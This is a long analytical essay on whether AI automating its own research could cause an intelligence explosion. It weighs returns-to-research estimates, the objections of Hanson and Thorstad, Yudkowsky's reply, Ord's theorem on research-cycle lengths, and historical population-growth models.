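| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden allow for an error of a factor of three either way, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and roughly a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Several of their adjustments are as large as the effect they want to measure. The first doubles the figure, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Without it, the final figure would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down.

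Davidson and Houlden use these numbers to simulate what happens once AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They find about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. In their central case, progress accelerates at first, then slows after software has improved by a few orders of magnitude.

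Most of this speed comes from the initial jump at full automation rather than later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a central value of 8. By comparison, with an exponent of 1.05, ten further doublings shorten the doubling time by less than a third. A company could therefore see several years of progress in one year even if the exponent were slightly below 1.

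*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before full automation, with AI improving in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Each has its own returns ratio, and progress keeps accelerating only if both ratios are above 1.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, AI does an enormous amount of work on some tasks while the tasks left to people hold back the research, as in the 90% example under Amdahl's law. If only capability improves fast enough, AI takes over more and more tasks with the same amount of AI labor, so each task gets less of it. Greater efficiency plays the same role here as population growth in Jones's model because it adds workers.

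To estimate efficiency gains, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and gets a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. The main estimate comes from the prices of openly available models that reach the same score on a test of graduate-level science. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

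The share of tasks that AI can do is harder to observe, so Tadepalli infers it from *time horizons*, which the nonprofit evaluator METR measures. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to better software. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's test set that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives a returns ratio for capability of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that an AI laboratory's work is spread over short and long tasks in the same way as METR's 96 test tasks.

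Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the ranges of uncertainty. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Efficiency was the lower ratio in 80% of them, which suggests that the price of AI labor is more likely to be an obstacle than the range of things AI can do. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and it compares growth rates from different periods.

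Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns ratio from computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made two estimates in 2025, from language models and computer vision. Tadepalli lists these earlier estimates alongside the others.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | growth of several kinds of software relative to research effort | none given | 1–4 |
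| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli (efficiency) | cost of running AI at fixed performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The estimates may also share a bias. Compute for experiments grew quickly in the same years as the research staff, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. Davidson and Houlden correct for this by judgment, reducing their figure from 4 to 3. Tadepalli notes the problem but does not correct for it.

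### Cheaper labor and greater intelligence

Because A stands for efficiency in the derivation above, an r greater than 1 gives only what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows rapidly but they are no better than before. I. J. Good expected machines to become more intelligent, not just more numerous.

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Yudkowsky had already written in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual output. He thinks adding minds is worth less than making them larger or faster, and that improving their design is worth most.

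Ord regards the labor model as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful than making it cheaper. This is reasonable, but the bound applies only to the pace of research and doesn't guarantee that the research produces superintelligence.

Davidson and Houlden try to account for intelligence by converting it into an equivalent number of copies. If a more capable model speeds up research as much as twice as many copies of the old one would, they count it as one doubling of software. This works if the conversion rate between quality and quantity is stable. They have some evidence for the rate over the range of ability found so far, but none for minds beyond the best humans. Tadepalli separates quality from quantity when deciding which tasks AI can do, but within a task he also treats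 better work as equivalent to more work. He acknowledges that his model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgment about which research to pursue.

So the estimates are better evidence of how fast research could go than of how intelligent the resulting AI would be. Inferring the second from the first requires showing that more research keeps producing AI with abilities that no quantity of earlier AI had. Chess programs and mathematical proofs provide examples, but nobody has measured the general rate at which research produces such abilities.

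### Hanson's and Thorstad's objections

Hanson made the basic objection in 1998, in his exchange with Vinge. He thought people were imagining an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter, working faster each time because it is smarter, and were assuming that the task stays equally hard. In the growth equation, this engineer has λ = 1 and β = 0, so r is 2. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes 12 months, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite after 24.

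Hanson replied that people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores rose at a steady pace over the twentieth century. Computers made chip engineers far more productive, yet Moore's law did not accelerate, because the design work got harder. He added that a one-time gain in thinking speed causes a one-time jump in output, not permanently faster growth. Similarly, in Jones's model, a larger research staff speeds up progress only until the increase in difficulty catches up.

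He was right that β isn't zero, and recent models all include this. But his objection rules out an intelligence explosion only if β is at least as large as λ, and his examples don't show that. In most of them, the improvement feeds back only partly. Better chips, for example, helped engineers with their calculations but didn't multiply the number of engineers.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) makes the case much more fully. The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that anyone has justified the claim that growth will then continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can delay the whole process, physical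 limits rule out some routes to growth, and intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it.

He cites evidence from several fields that new ideas are getting harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI researchers would face the same trend, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the people working on them.

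The semiconductor figures don't support his conclusion. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, the usual form of Moore's law, it doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. Research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output, a returns ratio of about 5. Research got much harder, but progress would have accelerated if the supply of researchers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors. Drug research looks far worse by the same standard. Fields differ so much that we can't tell whether AI progress would accelerate without measuring how much harder it gets to find ideas in AI research.

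Thorstad's point about how long growth can last is stronger. A well-known 1960 model fitted world population data with hyperbolic growth and implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. Birth rates fell instead, and Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, a returns ratio measured accurately over a few years may not hold through the next thousandfold improvement. Davidson and Houlden partly agree, since they let returns fall to zero as software approaches a ceiling. They place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate research, though they say this estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

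Thorstad applies the same test to two philosophers who defend the hypothesis. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by arguing that a relatively small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design computers.

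In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines AI's rate of progress as the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He lists reasons why recalcitrance might be low, such as the many quick improvements people could make to the first working brain emulation. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but finds no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

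His last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on leading chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

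Whether improvement looks exponential depends heavily on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in a player's rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential improvement, and says that nobody has done so. METR's time horizons, first published in 2025, are such a measure. But they measure the length of tasks AI can complete, not intelligence, and part of their growth came from exponentially growing compute, so they meet his challenge without refuting his argument. The loop depends on whether better performance, on any scale, speeds up the next improvement enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

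### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky puts this question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI, or a group of AIs, uses its thinking to get larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more thinking. He contrasts three possible outcomes.

In what he calls a fizzle, steady gains in performance require exponentially more computing. If 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3 (the base-10 logarithm of 1,000), then reinvesting that gain raises the total only to about 3.001, and progress practically stops. In a combustion, returns are just high enough for the world economy to keep growing exponentially, and the growth rate rises as AI takes over more of the work. In an explosion, one AI gets large returns quickly, for example by rewriting its software or renting more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

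He expects an explosion, and his main evidence is human evolution. If returns had diminished sharply, natural selection should have needed far longer for each successive improvement in the brains of human ancestors. He sees no sign that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection also worked without foresight and did not become more effective as brains improved. An AI that redesigns itself would become better at redesign as it improved, so the same returns should lead to runaway growth.

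This is also a reply to Hanson's examples. People invented farming, science and computers, but could not use the gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change how their brains work. Steady growth under those conditions is weak evidence about what happens once the designer itself can improve.

The evolutionary argument alone does not establish the faster-than-exponential growth that Yudkowsky wants to show. He describes intelligence as rising linearly, or moderately faster than linearly, with total selection pressure. If the relation is linear and an AI's design power is proportional to its intelligence, then its rate of improvement is proportional to its intelligence too, so r is 1 and growth is only exponential. Duplicated effort would lower r below 1. For r to exceed 1, either the relation must be steeper than linear or design power must rise faster than intelligence.

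We can't use fossils to decide between these possibilities, because neither brain size nor stone tools provide a natural unit of intelligence. This evidence also comes from the one lineage that led to people who could study it, so it would leave out a lineage that stopped becoming more intelligent.

Yudkowsky says that researchers don't understand intelligence well enough for exact calculations, and he presents the subject as an open problem. He proposes that each camp state its return curves precisely enough to test them against history. A curve would fail that test if it implied that ten chimpanzees could replace one human, or if it predicted accelerating growth for a species that couldn't change its own brain.

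### What each side would have to show

An intelligence explosion requires the returns ratio to be above 1 when AI takes over research and to stay there until AI is well past human ability. The ratio has to stay above 1 even with a limited supply of experiments, and the extra research has to produce better minds as well as cheaper ones. As with Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the ratio doesn't have to hold beyond superintelligence.

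Skeptics have to show that research difficulty rises faster than the effort AI adds, or that compute for experiments caps that effort, and that this happens before AI has far surpassed people. Showing that research gets harder isn't enough. Thorstad thinks the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion. That is fair for anyone confident of one, but most central estimates are just above the threshold, with wide ranges that extend to both sides of it, so the evidence doesn't justify confidence that there won't be an explosion either.

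More historical data of the same kind would not help much, because staff, compute and model size have all grown together, so their effects are hard to separate. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An AI company could learn more by giving similar research teams different amounts of AI labor and the same amount of compute, or the reverse, and recording how much each team improves the software.

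## How the length of each research cycle limits the growth

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so any gain in AI immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work before the gain helps with further research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that recent models neglect generation time and so make infinite growth look easier to reach than it is.

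Some feedback loops move in steps so short that a continuous equation describes them well enough. For example, if a microphone stands 30 meters from a loudspeaker, the feedback gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time sound takes to travel between them. But in AI research, a step can last months or years.

### Infinitely many cycles in a finite time

If every research cycle takes a year, ten years contain ten cycles. Each cycle adds a finite amount to AI's capability, so the total gain is finite too, however large the individual gains are. In one of Ord's examples, each cycle adds e^A to a capability of A. The result is a tower of exponentials that gains a level every cycle, but it is still finite on every date. The same holds if the cycles get shorter but never fall below some fixed minimum, such as one day.

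Capability can therefore become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before that date. Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T_n be the length of the nth cycle and ΔA_n the gain in capability that it brings. Growth is *singular* if capability passes every finite level before some finite date. Then:

growth is singular if and only if Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n = ∞

In words, the generation times must add up to a finite total and the gains must add up to infinity.

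If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles end before any given date, so capability is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never exceeds its starting level plus that total. Both conditions are therefore necessary. Together they are also sufficient. Let t∞ be the sum of all the generation times. Capability passes any given level after a finite number of cycles, and those cycles all end before t∞.

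Greatly exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth cycle lasts 12/n months, the first five cycles take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and the hundredth takes less than four days. The total time still grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If the first cycle instead takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the cycles together take 24 months, and adding a single point of capability per cycle is enough for a singularity.

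Researchers more often report doubling times, which don't work in the theorem. Suppose each cycle lasts 12 months, and AI improves 2-fold in the first, then 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. The doubling time is 12 months in the first year, then 6, 3 and 1.5. If the series continues, the doubling times add up to 24 months, but after 24 months AI has improved only 8-fold. The sum counts only one doubling from each year, while each year contains twice as many doublings as the last, which together take 12 months. A doubling time that shrinks toward zero indicates super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential curve but need not be singular.

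### Moore's law applied to itself

The classic example of shrinking cycles starts with computers that double in speed every two years. Suppose AI running on those computers takes over the research behind the doubling. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, after which computing speed is infinite.

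This is Ord's simplified version of a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that computing costs initially halve every four years, and that the pace increases in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. If a year's spending on artificial scientists would buy, at initial prices, as much research capacity as all the human ones have, the model reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff remarked that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He expected the research community to grow at least 100-fold in the 11-year case.

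Yudkowsky used the four-year series in a 1996 message that Hanson (1996) quoted on a mailing list. Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback. He did not consider it a plausible scenario, since nothing justified extending the doublings forever.

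If no cycle can take less than a month, the first five cycles still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of 46.5, and computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth cycle would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later cycle take a month. Speed then doubles every month, which is exponential growth. At month 48, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers run at 64 times their starting speed. A year later they run at 262,144 times their starting speed.

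### Faster than exponential but never infinite

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Knowledge then grows exponentially if their speed is proportional to knowledge, but to Moravec's surprise, it becomes infinite at a finite date if their speed is proportional to the square of knowledge.

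Ord's theorem explains the difference. If n units of knowledge make computers n times as fast, the times needed to gain successive units are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have no finite sum. If n units make computers n² times as fast, the times are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then found equations whose solutions overtake every exponential but, unlike those of the growth equation with an exponent above 1, never reach infinity. In the simplest kind, the rate of growth is roughly A log A. The table compares one of these solutions with an exponential and a singular curve. All three start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate.

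| Time | Exponential: rate = A | In between: rate = A × (1 + log A) | Singular: rate = A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 595 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 194 million | 35 |
| 9 | 8,103 | about 10^3519 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 22,026 | about 10^9565 | infinite |

The middle curve has no singularity, but it is far above the singular curve until just before the singularity. A forecaster concerned with the first nine units of time should therefore worry more about the middle curve.

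Ord thinks A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, for example by learning from the others. He notes that Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids the infinity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would "still be finite but so extreme" that they would seem to rupture human history.

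In continuous models, super-exponential growth without a singularity occurs only under a narrow range of conditions. A little more duplicated effort, or slightly harder problems, would make growth too slow to qualify. The range is much wider when cycles have a minimum length. It then includes every loop whose gains grow more than proportionally with capability, even one in which each gain equals the square of capability (A²), which would reach infinity in finite time in a continuous model. Ord therefore calls super-exponential growth without a singularity the default for stepwise loops. Growth is super-exponential only if the proportional gains keep rising. If each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, as in the Moore's law example, a minimum cycle length leads to exponential growth.

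### What sets the minimum length

A cycle of AI development can take seconds when an AI agent rewrites the software around it, while developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. But Ord expects the very short cycles to stall if nothing else about the AI improves.

Amdahl's law applies to the length of a cycle too. Suppose a company releases a new model every 15 months, and training takes three of those months. If AI did the other 12 months of work 100 times as fast, the cycle would still last just over three months, so progress would be about five times as fast.

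Training need not stay at three months, however. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson points out that a company can use a gain in training efficiency to train either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in less time. Ignoring retraining, he estimates that software must double about five times before progress runs twice as fast. Retraining raises this to six, because the company uses one doubling to halve the length of its training runs. Progress still accelerates, but takes about 20% longer to do so.

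Retraining causes a longer delay if full automation comes suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson simulated a company whose software would double in 35 days with the AI labor it has at the start. Without retraining, the simulation reaches infinity after about 5 months. With retraining, it takes about 16 months if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about 10 months if it lasts 30 days.

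These simulations let training become ever faster, but Davidson warns that retraining could cause much longer delays if companies can't spread a run over enough chips to finish it sooner. Ord expects training times to stop falling at some minimum, which would end any singular growth early. Neither knows what that minimum is. If each cycle doubles capability, a three-month minimum would limit growth to 16-fold a year, and a one-month minimum to about 4,000-fold.

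Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models had grown about 1.2 times longer each year since 2010. But companies choose how long to train, and faster progress favors shorter runs, since a run that starts later can use better hardware and a larger budget. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* uses a simple model in which the best length is 1/g years, where g is the yearly growth rate of the compute that companies can put into a run. It estimates g at 1.31, which gives about nine months. If better software had the same effect as more compute and doubled efficiency every month, g would be about 8.3 and the best length about six weeks.

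Experiments are harder to shorten when an idea has to be tested near full scale. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, identify expensive experiments and training time as bottlenecks and find possible workarounds for both.

Chip factories probably have the longest minimum cycle time. AI could speed up chip design and, with capable robots, construction, but a new manufacturing method still has to work on physical materials.

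Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the later training on tasks with checkable answers. Those figures would show whether cycles are still getting shorter, which doubling times can't show.

### Choosing a scale for intelligence

According to Thorstad, any singularity hypothesis must first specify which quantity is supposed to grow. This is difficult for intelligence because researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Even if they agreed on which of two systems is more intelligent, they would still need a scale to measure how much more intelligent it is.

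The computer scientist Ed Felten encountered this problem in a 2018 blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Like Thorstad, he started from chess programs, whose Elo ratings had risen linearly but required exponential growth in computing power. Felten suggested that designing machines might be similar, with the rate of improvement proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then grow like t log t, only slightly faster than linearly.

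Readers objected that Elo is a logarithmic scale. In his next post, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that an exponentiated Elo rating predicts game results equally well. He still considered Elo the natural choice, partly because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

That convention is convenient for organizing tournaments but is weak evidence about intelligence explosions. If we exponentiate Felten's curve, t log t becomes t^t, which eventually exceeds every exponential. The same machines, with the same skills on the same dates, would be making almost linear progress on one scale and super-exponential progress on the other.

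Ord shows that singular growth depends much less on the choice of scale. If a quantity passes every finite level by some date, its logarithm does too, so switching between the two scales cannot create or remove a singularity. Felten's curve is finite at every date on both scales.

Other changes of scale do affect whether measured ability becomes infinite. Felten describes a chess player that makes a suboptimal move in 1% of positions, or one error per 100 moves on average. As its error rate falls to zero, the average number of moves between errors, a reasonable measure of skill, becomes infinite. Its Elo rating stays finite because no player can do better than perfect play, which Felten, citing research by Ken Regan, put at about 3600.

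Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity, because it results from how they measure something. Ord warns that METR's time horizons could produce one. An infinite time horizon would mean that AI completes tasks like those in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long they are. The AI might still be bad at learning from a few examples or at creative work.

### Explosions that stay finite

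Felten began his series with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, which argued that AI growth will not literally become infinite. He also thought super-exponential growth unlikely, since almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows that way. This left exponential growth, which he compared to a savings account that pays 1% a year and never produces a "wealth explosion".

The human population is a large exception to his generalization, since its growth rate rose for much of the last million years. The savings account shows only that slow exponential growth isn't an explosion, since money growing at 1% a year takes about 70 years to double. Felten acknowledged that faster growth might be different, and considered Moore's law, with growth of 60% a year. He thought that even a ten-billion-fold gain in computing power had not fundamentally changed human life. But, as in Hanson's examples,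 those gains fed back only partly into research.

Ord sketches a more likely course in four phases. Human researchers first improve AI at an exponential rate. As AI takes over their work, generation times fall toward the time machines alone would need, and growth is super-exponential. When generation times stop falling, growth becomes exponential again but much faster than before. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches some ceiling.

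The ceiling might be well below the best possible intelligence. Progress could stop because of limits in silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or because the first AI in the series had a flaw that its successors could not overcome. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels, and neither would have to produce an all-knowing machine.

It would be hard to tell from inside such a process which kind of growth was under way. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that, and the pattern continued, it would improve about 310-fold in a year. This growth is super-exponential but never reaches a singularity. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on how the process continues forever. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI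 Self-Improvement* (2026), the delay in the feedback determines how quickly the effects of self-reinforcement become visible, and fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-reinforcement.

An intelligence explosion requires enough short research cycles to carry AI far beyond human ability before progress reaches a ceiling, but it does not require a singularity. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, would produce a decade's worth of human-only progress each year. Describing the speed this way also avoids the problem of scale, because it compares the dates on which AI reaches the same abilities, whatever numbers people assign to those abilities.

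## Rapid gains in intelligence without self-improving AI

Neither the growth definition nor Yudkowsky's 2007 essay requires the improving minds to be AIs. In the essay, the feedback loop is complete once technology can "create minds smarter than the smartest existing humans". The other routes on Vinge's list differ from AI, and from each other, in how directly gains in intelligence lead to further gains, how long each cycle takes and what would stop the process.

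### Improving human minds

Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably "a much easier road" to superhuman minds than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making people intelligent. He counted ordinary tools as first steps, writing in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence. He recommended chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and interfaces that would free computer users from their desks.

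Smartphones have since given billions of people such an interface without setting off an explosion. They supply information and contact with other people, but they don't make their users much better at designing phones. A brain–computer interface that made people better engineers would contribute more directly to its own improvement, since its users could design the next model. If every model needed a new implant, each cycle would include safety trials, surgery and time to learn to use it, which together would probably take years. Cycles could be much shorter if most of the gains came from software updates.

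The unimproved parts of the brain would limit this route. By Amdahl's law, a device that did 90% of a user's thinking instantly would make the user at most ten times as fast. To get past that limit, designers would have to move more of the thinking into the device, and the combined system would then be more like an AI than an enhanced person.

Biological enhancement is the only one of Vinge's four routes that doesn't depend largely on better computer hardware. Enhanced scientists could find better enhancements for the next generation, creating a feedback loop. But if the treatment works only on embryos, each cycle would take about 25 years, while the next generation grows up and trains. A drug or gene therapy for adults would cut the cycle to the length of a medical trial, which is still slow compared with training an AI model. Enhanced people might have more effect by building AI sooner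 than by improving the enhancements.

Engineers might also scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. More accurate scans wouldn't make the copy smarter than the original, as Chalmers pointed out, but faster hardware would make it think faster. Vinge called a human-level mind on fast hardware "weak superhumanity". At his figure of a million times human speed, it would live through about 19,000 years in a week. He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give a very fast dog any human insight.

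The comparison with dogs isn't quite fair, because only people do research. Fast copies of good neuroscientists could study their own brains and test changes on further copies. They would still have to wait for anything that happens outside the computer, such as making more chips. Nobody knows how hard it is to improve a human brain by editing a copy.

Sandberg concludes from his survey of growth models that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once people can copy minds, whether AIs or emulated brains. A laboratory could then add a trained researcher whenever it got another computer, instead of waiting 25 years. Brain emulation is the hardest route to distinguish from AI, since an emulation is software that its owners can run, copy and edit. Human enhancement can satisfy the growth definition, but cycles of a few months or less seem to require much of the thinking to run as software.

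### Population growth as a slow loop

For most of human history, people have been using technology to support more inventors, who then improve the technology. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

He starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. The growth rate of technology, A, is then proportional to the population, p:

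(dA/dt) / A = g × p

Here g is research productivity per person. Kremer's other assumption comes from Malthus. The amount of land is fixed, so output is A × p^α, with α below 1, and each additional person adds less than the one before. Population grows until income per person falls to a fixed level, where growth stops. Better technology therefore leads to more people but not to richer people. If α is 2/3, for example, a 10% improvement in technology supports about 33% more people. Together, the two assumptions imply that

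(dp/dt) / p = [g / (1 − α)] × p

Multiplying both sides by p gives the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, as it did for Hanson's imaginary engineer.

The table shows some of Kremer's population estimates, which are very rough for the early dates. The growth rates are yearly averages for the period after each date. If the model were exact, the last column would be constant.

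| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth (%) divided by population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41 |

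The last column varies by a factor of about eight, which is small compared with the nearly 7,000-fold rise in the growth rate up to 1960. The table leaves out some bad periods, including the 1200s and 1300s, when the Mongol invasions and the Black Death stopped or reversed growth.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people make more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometer, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and everyone on Flinders Island had died out.

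Kremer calculates that this order would have a 1 in 120 chance of occurring if population had no effect. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. When Kremer fits the model to the Old World, it predicts only about a sixth of the actual population density in the Americas.

The loop between population and technology weakened as people got richer. When population can't keep up with technology, income per person rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Better technology then adds fewer inventors. The 1960 model predicted an infinite population on November 13, 2026, but by 2020 population growth had fallen to about 1% a year, according to David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

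Roodman fitted a similar equation to the output of the world economy since 10,000 BC. His exponent is 1.55, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. His median estimate of the year when output becomes infinite is 2047. He doesn't take this literally, but thinks it may mean the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. The equation doesn't explain why output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820.

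In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel found that this kind of model may no longer predict runaway growth if researchers use more recent data to estimate a key parameter. He also thinks the model probably exaggerates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. In a comment on the essay, Roodman replied that super-exponential growth requires only an exponent above 1, not Kremer's 2. Roodman is correct, but his point doesn't settle how much early growth came from innovation.

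For most of this long history, better technology led to more people, who then invented more technology. Hanson's examples, rising IQ scores and better engineering tools, only partly fed back into further gains. The lack of any acceleration from them therefore only seems to conflict with the historical pattern.

Better tools could in principle speed up the research that improves them, even without more people. In one model that Sandberg reviews, research output depends on existing technology to the power θ and on research equipment and other capital to the power β. With a fixed population, growth can still reach infinity in a finite time if θ + β is above 1. Values of 0.7 and 0.4 would be enough, for example, though each is below 1. Moore's law kept a steady pace even as the research staff grew, which suggests that engineers' tools didn't contribute enough to meet this condition.

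Kremer's process is a feedback loop, but in his basic model nobody becomes better at inventing, so it resembles Ord's labour explosion more than Good's intelligence explosion. It was also very slow. At the growth rates in the table, the population would take more than 200,000 years to double at first and about 35 years when growth was fastest.

### Societies of people and machines

Vinge's remaining route was a computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. In 1993 he thought the Internet was developing faster than the other kinds of intelligence amplification and might bring the singularity first. In his 1998 replies to Hanson's commentators, he also described a scenario that might prevent this, though he didn't claim it was true. Large distributed systems could be so hard to coordinate that the effectiveness of software would rise only with the logarithm of hardware power.

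In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new forms of social organization, without upgrades to individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. They consider a Sumerian grain accounting system more intelligent than the scribe who ran it, who didn't understand its effect on the whole economy. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city" in the next explosion, through eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents or more.

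Kremer's example of the Tasmanians fits this view quite well. This small, isolated group lost tools that its ancestors had made, and nothing suggests that a change in their brains caused the loss.

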